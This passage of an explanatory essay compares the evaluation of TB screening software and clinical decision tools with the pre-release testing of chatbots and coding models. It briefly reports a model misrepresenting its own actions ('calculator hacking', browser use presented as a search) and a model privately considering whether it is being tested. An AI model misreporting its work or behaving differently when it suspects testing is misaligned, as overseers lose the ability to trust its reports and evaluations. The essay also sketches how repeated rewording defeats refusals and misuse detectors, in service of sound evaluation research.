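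The statement sets no universal threshold, as Chen, Pan and colleagues point out, and it stresses that each product needs its own evaluation as versions change. A programme that buys one of the six still has to choose and check a threshold. The toolkit explains how to do that, but it is written for programmes that have already decided, on other grounds, to use CAD. The toolkit's protocol gives everyone in the study a sputum test, which removes verification bias but leads to the costs in the table above. WHO leaves it to health ministries and programme managers to determine whether screening with CAD improves health.

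### Better decisions without better outcomes

Accuracy can improve while patients' health stays much the same. Two studies of AI Consult, a tool used at Penda Health, a private chain of clinics in Nairobi, illustrate this. AI Consult uses a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to check what clinicians type into patients' records, rather than to screen patients. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and often no senior doctor to ask.

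The earlier study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), compared clinicians who had the tool with clinicians who did not, across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians read the visit records and found 13% fewer treatment errors and 16% fewer diagnostic errors in the AI group, or about one diagnostic error avoided for every 18 visits. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

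The physicians judged errors from the written record, and the tool prompts clinicians to write fuller records. History-taking errors, which depend heavily on what the clinician writes down, fell by 32%, the largest drop of any error type. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect better notes more than better care. Several of the researchers also worked for Penda or for OpenAI, which makes the underlying model.

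The later study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool. It enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing unplanned hospital or emergency care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription.

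| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI, but after adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The two groups came from different mixes of clinics, which probably explains the reversal. For example, one clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the comparison group, while another supplied 90 and 585. The adjusted difference could be due to chance, and plausible values range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI to one more.

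Clinicians with AI made better decisions in the 2,000 visits that experts reviewed. Their odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high as those of clinicians without AI, and their odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. The groups did not differ detectably in correct use of antibiotics or in the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure. Spending on antibiotics was about $0.15 lower per patient with AI, more than the $0.04 that the model cost to run.

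The trial was too small to reliably detect a modest benefit. Agweyu and colleagues planned for 9,000 patients, enough to detect a halving of treatment failure from 2% to 1%. They would have needed roughly 40,000 to detect a fall from 2% to 1.5%, and a trial of this size had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a real fall that small. They estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a benefit for hospital admissions and deaths, which are rarer. The result rules out a large benefit in clinics like these but not a small one. The earlier study's follow-up calls also pointed to a small benefit that might be chance.

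Better decisions do not always lead to better outcomes. One of the researchers says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients recover whatever the clinician does. Penda's clinics also already had regular audits and feedback, which left less room to improve. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases and ignored it in 23.2%. Screening tools have the same problem when a flagged patient never gets a sputum test.

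The trial used GPT-4o, and much stronger models have come out since. A stronger model might give better advice, but it would not change how many patients recover on their own, and its advice would help only if clinicians acted on it.

A TB programme faces the same difficulty if it tries to show that CAD saves lives, because deaths are rare among the people screened. The number of people who start treatment for confirmed TB is a more practical outcome. It depends on every step from the X-ray to the first dose, and the programme can measure it in a staged rollout.

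### The cost of waiting

Waiting for these studies would take years, and many of the places that need the tools have no one to read an X-ray. WHO (2025) says the main obstacle to screening on the scale needed is the supply of cheap, accurate tools. WHO (2021) conditionally recommended that CAD could replace human readers, even though it rated the certainty of the evidence as low.

Arithmetic supports much of the objection. In the village study above, 13,900 Xpert tests would find at most 139 people with TB. If the programme used the same tests only on people the software flagged, it could screen about 129,000 villagers and find about 1,160. Confirming every negative result could therefore mean missing about 1,000 cases, if Xpert tests are the only thing in short supply. Testing one in ten of the people the software cleared would mean missing about 100. It makes little sense for every district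 to accept that loss, but a health ministry could run one large study and share the result among districts with similar populations.

If there is no alternative, even a poor tool helps. Software with 60% sensitivity finds 600 of every 1,000 people with TB who come for screening, and without it the programme would find none of them. The case for a poor tool is weaker where staff could instead ask about symptoms, send X-rays to a radiologist elsewhere or give an Xpert test to everyone with a long cough. A tool that sends many healthy people for testing uses up supplies that those services need, and people it wrongly clears may wait longer before seeking help.

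The danger is clearest in people with advanced HIV. Chen, Pan and colleagues cite a clinic cohort in Maputo, Mozambique, in which qXR flagged only 58 of 116 people whom doctors had diagnosed with TB. Laboratory tests had confirmed only 24 of those diagnoses, so the software's true sensitivity is unknown. But WHO recommends immediate sputum and urine tests for people with HIV who have TB symptoms or are seriously ill. A clinic that used CAD to decide which of them to test would withhold recommended tests from those the software didn't flag.

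Some of the preparation can be done before the software arrives, so it doesn't cause delay. WHO's toolkit suggests that countries planning to buy CAD start collecting X-rays and sputum results from everyone who comes for screening, then run the software on the stored images once they have it. The same images and results can be used to check each later version within days, without new patients.

The evidence required before using a tool should depend on what it replaces. A district with no one to read X-rays could reasonably start after a few weeks of silent running, in which staff see only the highest scores so that people with obvious disease still get tested. It should set a threshold that refers no more people than its laboratory can test, and each month it should test a sample of the people the tool clears. A hospital that wants to replace its radiologist, or to use CAD to ration Xpert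 tests among patients with symptoms, can wait for a full accuracy study because its patients already have a working service.

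## What this implies for testing AI systems before release

Developers of chatbots, coding assistants and other general AI systems also test them before release, and use the results to predict how they will behave afterwards. A system that fails in 1% of its tests will fail in about 1% of real uses only if six premises hold. Each of them has failed for a screening tool:

| Premise | What happened when it failed in screening |
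|---|---|
| The test cases resemble those in use | Spectrum effect: in one hospital in Lima, qXR's specificity was 94% in one group of patients and 32% in another |
| Someone checks the outcome whatever the system's answer | Verification bias: in Uganda, qXR's sensitivity was 79% or 66%, depending on how many untested people had TB |
| The yardstick is right | In Khayelitsha, qXR's PPV rose from 13% to 33% when extra sputum samples counted |
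| Researchers convert error rates to real frequencies | Prevalence: a tool with 90% sensitivity and specificity has a PPV of 69% where 20% are ill and 8% where 1% are |
| The version and settings match those in use | In Vietnam, an updated Lunit program flagged 2,138 people instead of 1,568 at the same threshold |
| Failed outputs and human steps count | In India, Google's retinal tool gave no result for 20.9% of sampled images |

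The same failures occur outside diagnostic imaging.

### Test cases that resemble real use

Some software suggests diagnoses for people with rare diseases by comparing a patient's symptoms with disease profiles in the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), a public database, and ranking the diseases by how well they match. Benchmarks for this software, which are fixed sets of test cases with known answers, often take their patients from published case reports. HPO's curators add symptoms from the same reports to the disease profiles. A benchmark may therefore test the software on a patient whose own case report was used in the profile of the correct disease.

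Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Observed, Curated, Reused*, measured the effect on 991 patients from 154 publications. They scored each ranking by its reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the correct disease comes first, ½ if it comes second, and so on. The main ranking method averaged 0.26 with the last HPO release before a patient's case report entered the database, and 0.84 with the first release that included the report. When the researchers removed every entry citing the report from the later release, the average fell to 0.05. Adding unrelated papers from the same period changed the score by 0.002.

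The 0.05 probably underestimates the software's performance, because the deletion also removed symptoms that other papers supported, and rival diseases had gained entries in the meantime. A new patient in a clinic has no case report in the database, so 0.26 is a better estimate than 0.84 of how the software would perform there.

Language models can learn test answers during training in a similar way. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model has to fix each one without seeing the tests that grade its fix. Many companies train models on the same public projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks.

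Test cases can also be harder than real ones. Safety teams collect prompts that made earlier models misbehave because such prompts find faults quickly, but they are a poor guide to how often a fault will occur. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether OpenAI's collection of such prompts could predict which kinds of forbidden content would become more or less common after a new model's release. For the kinds whose rate changed by at least half, the prompts predicted the direction correctly 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

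The researchers then tried a method closer to enrolling every patient in order of arrival. They took a random sample of real conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. This method predicted the direction 92% of the time.

### Checking the answers that looked right

OpenAI audited the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that one model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the benchmark is seriously flawed. Nobody audited the other 362 tasks, and a review that starts from failures is more likely to find tests that reject correct solutions than tests that accept wrong ones.

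OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspect by examining the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts. Five engineers then reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken. For about 69 tasks, the most common complaint was that the tests passed incomplete fixes, which makes models look better than they are. The other 445 tasks had no human review, so more than 249 could be broken.

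Recording a symptom that nobody looked for as absent is a related mistake in medical records and databases. In one of the HPO experiments, a ranking method that counted missing symptoms as evidence against a disease averaged 0.074. Adjusting the penalty raised the score to 0.229, and ignoring missing symptoms raised it to 0.266.

Public records of AI failures are similarly incomplete. *Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2026) points out that incident databases contain only events visible enough for someone to report. A rise in reported incidents may therefore mean more failures, more users or more journalists paying attention.

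### Tests that reject correct answers

The most common fault in the first audit was a test that required details missing from the task description. In one task, the tests required a function called get_annotation, but the description did not include that name, so a correct solution that used a different name would fail. In another 18.8% of the audited tasks, the tests checked for features that were not in the description.

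These faults limit the score a model can legitimately reach. If 82 of 500 tasks are effectively impossible, a model that solves all the others scores 83.6%. The best published score was 80.9% when OpenAI wrote its report, so much of the apparent room for improvement did not exist.

GPT-5.2 still solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible because of their faulty tests, which added about six percentage points to its score on the 500-task benchmark. In one of them, it recalled release notes in its written reasoning that mentioned a parameter the tests required but the task did not specify. Faulty tests can therefore change models' rankings as well as their scores, because they favour models that remember the original answer. The research group Epoch AI, which had earlier estimated that 5–10% of the tasks contained errors, now labels the benchmark "flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified*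 page.

### Rare misuse and rare failures

Suppose a company runs a detector over requests to its chatbot, to catch people seeking help with something dangerous. The detector flags 99% of such misuse and only 0.1% of other requests, so it has 99% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity. Misuse occurs once in 100,000 requests. Ten million requests would produce the following:

| | Misuse | Other requests | Total |
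|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 10,000 | 10,099 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 9,989,900 | 9,989,901 |
| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |

About 1% of the detector's flags are correct, so suspending every flagged account would punish about 100 innocent users for each guilty one. For half of its flags to be correct, the detector would need a specificity of 99.999%.

A second detector could check the flagged requests, as Xpert checks people flagged by CAD. If it were equally accurate and made its mistakes independently of the first, it would flag 98 cases of misuse and 10 false alarms, so 91% of its flags would be right. But two language models that read the same text are likely to share some mistakes, so the real figure would be lower.

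Finding the misuse that a detector misses is harder still. A TB programme can learn a lot from testing 100 cleared people a month, because TB is fairly common among the people it screens. Misuse is much rarer. If the detector caught only half of it, the ten million requests would contain 50 missed cases, and a random sample of 10,000 cleared requests would have about a one-in-twenty chance of including any of them. Reviewers would have to sample more heavily where misuse is likely and then correct for the uneven sampling, as Williams and colleagues suggest for rare failures in general.

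Tests for rare failures have the same problem. If a system fails in a share *p* of uses, its chance of passing *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 0.3%, it would pass 1,000 tests in a row 5% of the time. Zero failures in 1,000 tests is therefore compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with any failure rate up to about 0.3%. For *n* tests with no failures, this upper limit is roughly 3 ÷ *n*.

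| Tests without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures at that rate in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 30 |

By the same rule, showing that the detector has a specificity of 99.999% would take about 300,000 innocent requests without a false alarm. The rule also requires the number of tests, which companies do not always publish. In Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complain that the system card for GPT-6 Astra omits the number of items in its internal test of false statements. (A system card is the report that a company publishes on a model's abilities and risks.)

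In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to get more information from each test. A language model's answers vary, so a prompt it refuses once may work on the thousandth attempt. The researchers therefore measure the probability that a prompt works, not only whether it worked. They then look at how the highest probability in a set of prompts grows with the size of the set, and extend that trend to larger sets.

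For example, suppose the most dangerous of 100 prompts works once in 10⁶ attempts, and the most dangerous of 1,000 works once in 10⁴. The exponent has fallen from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5. The method assumes it falls by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, so it would be about 2.7 for 10,000 prompts and 1.8 for 100,000. The most dangerous of 100,000 prompts would work about 1.7% of the time, even though the original tests produced no successes.

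Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. From sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the risk from the most dangerous prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true figure 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. These forecasts are imprecise, but more useful than a report of zero failures. They also assume realistic test prompts, drawn from the same source as the prompts people will use after release.

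### The same version and the same settings

A language model's score depends on the software around it, such as the tools it can use and the amount of text it may read and write. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded this software for SWE-bench Verified and raised the limits, and scores rose significantly with no change to the models. Epoch AI re-tested key models and, by default, shows only results from the new setup. A reader who compared an old score with a new one would credit the model with improvements that came from the new setup.

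Companies can also choose test conditions after seeing the results. Fortune reported that OpenAI had raised some of GPT-6 Astra's scores during a delay in publishing the model's announcement post, and quoted experts who wondered whether it had re-run tests under more favourable conditions. Choosing conditions this way is like choosing a screening tool's threshold on the same data that will measure its accuracy.

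Williams and colleagues measured how much such mismatches matter. They fixed forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at data from GPT-5.4's release. Their least accurate forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

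To find the cause of the errors, the team had GPT-5.4 answer its own users' conversations again in the test environment and compared the results with its behavior in real use. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the two environments. If the environments had matched perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The team had used different software from the live service to generate replies, and says it has since fixed this.

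### People who use the system

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested how well chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain each one. The researchers randomly assigned each of 1,298 adults in the UK to use one of three chatbots or whatever they would normally use at home, usually an internet search.

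| Chatbot | Named a relevant condition when given the whole scenario | Named one while talking to a participant | Participant named one in the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | Under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | Under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | Under 34.5% |

The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high for people without a chatbot as for people with one, so if a third of the chatbot users succeeded, about 47% of the others did. The two groups did about equally well at choosing what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and fewer than half of each group chose correctly.

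Part of the loss occurred because people left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. The rest of the loss occurred when people had to choose between suggestions. A chatbot named 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, only about a third of them relevant, and the conditions participants chose were hardly more likely to be relevant.

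Neither exam questions nor simulated patients, the usual substitutes for testing with people, would have predicted this. The chatbots scored higher on medical licensing exam questions matched to the scenarios than participants did on the scenarios with the chatbots' help. For some scenarios, the chatbots scored above 80% on the exam questions, while participants using them succeeded less than 20% of the time. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and they did poorly on different scenarios than people did.

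The study also left some failures out of its results. A technical fault stopped the chatbots from replying to 98 people in the GPT-4o and Llama 3 groups, and the researchers replaced those participants. The two groups had 683 participants after the replacements. Replacing people made sense in a study of how they use advice, but someone at home whose chatbot stops responding gets no advice.

The participants were not ill and may have tried less hard than worried patients would. The study took place in 2024, and current models are much stronger, but that may not help much, because the models in the study already named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when they had all the facts. Most of the accuracy was lost in the conversation, so a newer model would have to ask better questions and give clearer advice.

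### Where the comparison with medical tests fails

X-ray software for TB has an intended population, such as people aged 15 and over in a screening programme, and researchers can recruit a sample of it. A general chatbot has no fixed population, and its uses, which include homework, legal letters and computer code, change over time. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of the typical kind of misbehaviour varied more during a single model's release than between one model and the next.

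An outdated sample still gives a rough forecast. When the same team repeated its method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, its forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. But neither source would help forecast how a chatbot will behave in a new kind of use, such as when a company first lets it send emails.

Users also adapt: a person whose request a chatbot refuses can reword it or ask again, whereas tuberculosis does not change its appearance in response to screening software. If a forbidden request succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, someone who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A failure rate per request therefore understates the risk from a determined person. Jones and colleagues forecast only what happens when people do not adapt. A detector's sensitivity can also fall after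 release as the people it catches change tactics.

X-ray software cannot detect that it is in a validation study, but Claude Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of the transcripts from one audit, according to *Overview*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card. More realistic tests reduce this problem. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use, it correctly identified at least 98.9% of standard tests and mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests. It labeled their simulated conversations as tests at a rate close to that for real ones.

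Tempest-Walters thinks the main flaw in the comparison is that the measuring instrument and the thing it measures are the same kind of system. Companies often use one language model to grade another, as Williams and colleagues did with GPT-5. Xpert tests for bacterial DNA and CAD analyzes shadows on an X-ray, yet they miss some of the same people. Two language models that learned from similar text could share many more blind spots.

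AI developers have a large advantage over TB programmes because they can run a new model on stored conversations as often as they like, without asking anyone for a sample. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations, while a village study of 13,900 people needs about $180,700 worth of Xpert tests.

### RISED and its limits

Several frameworks try to turn lessons like these into a standard set of checks. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *RISED*, propose one for software that helps people make high-stakes decisions, mainly in medicine. It has five parts, and the name comes from their initials:

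- **Reliability:** fewer than 5% of decisions should change when the same information arrives in a different form, such as other units of measurement.
- **Inclusivity:** the AUC should differ by no more than 0.05 between the best-served and worst-served groups of patients, and the predicted risks should be about right in each group.
- **Sensitivity:** no more than 10% of decisions should change when the threshold moves anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9. This is unrelated to the usual meaning of sensitivity.
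- **Equity:** the scores should follow patients' actual need for care. This part only raises questions and cannot block a release.
- **Deployability:** the software should respond within half a second, and the factors behind its predictions should be similar from patient to patient.

On each main measure, the software passes if the whole 95% confidence interval is on the acceptable side of the limit and fails if the whole interval is on the unacceptable side. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

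Bellibatlu and colleagues applied RISED to seven sets of patient data, one of them artificial. In records of 99,492 American hospital stays, changes in how the data were recorded altered only 0.04% of a model's decisions. But the model's AUC differed by 0.26 between groups of patients, and moving its decision threshold changed up to 49.1% of its decisions. A model that did well on the first check could therefore do badly on the others. In a 2024 telephone survey that had dropped its questions on blood pressure and cholesterol, moving the threshold changed up to 64.2% of decisions.

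Some of the limits are questionable. In the Ugandan tents, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 changed the result for 6,107 of 52,835 people (11.6%). The TB software would fail the Sensitivity check, although the team lowered the threshold on purpose to find more cases. The gap between the best and worst groups also tends to be larger when the groups are small, even if the software works equally well for all of them. In one survey, leaving out two groups with only about 14 and 26 people in the test data reduced the gap from 0.33 to 0.22, which was still a clear failure.

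Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge that they took the limits from convention and have not checked them against what happens after release. They have not tried the framework with teams that deploy such software, and it cannot warn about kinds of patients missing from the data. It covers only software that gives yes-or-no answers, so it doesn't suit chatbots.

The larger problem is that RISED assumes its test data are representative and correctly labelled. If the data include only severe cases and healthy volunteers, or if the diagnoses in them are wrong, the software can pass every check and still do badly in a clinic. RISED is a cheap way to find unstable or uneven software before a proper study, and Bellibatlu and colleagues present it as preparation for silent running, not a replacement.

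### Releasing in stages

No practical amount of testing before release can rule out very rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have about a one-in-ten chance of including it. Part of the evidence therefore has to come from real use, and the developer can limit the harm by releasing the system to a small group of users first.

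Suppose a system fails seriously once in 100,000 uses and people would use it 10 million times a day. A full release would cause about 100 failures on the first day. A release to 1% of users would cause about one, and if three days passed without a failure, the developer could be fairly confident that the true rate was below one in 100,000. A limited release gives this assurance only if someone notices the failures, and for many kinds of misuse, noticing them depends on a detector that makes errors of its own.

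A staged release also lets the developer check its forecasts. Williams and colleagues propose that companies state the expected rate of each kind of misbehaviour before release, then measure it the same way afterwards. Across three releases, their own predicted rates correlated closely with the actual rates (0.91). But for GPT-5.4, their forecasts were no better overall than assuming the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. The forecasts did better for the kinds of misbehaviour that had changed most, which matter more to release decisions.

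When a single user could do great damage, limiting the number of users helps less than choosing them carefully. Anthropic did not at first release Claude Mythos Preview to the public, and thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, explains that the model could have given attackers a way into every major operating system and browser. The only earlier model he knows of that a company withheld in this way was OpenAI's GPT-2.

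If early users are volunteers, they are likely to be more skilled and more forgiving than later users, so their failure rate may understate the rate among later users. Similarly, a screening tool's accuracy among hospital outpatients is a poor guide to its accuracy in a village. Choosing accounts at random avoids this problem, as randomly choosing which clinics start first does in medicine. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights, the files that let anyone run it, has to finish these stages first because it cannot take the files back.
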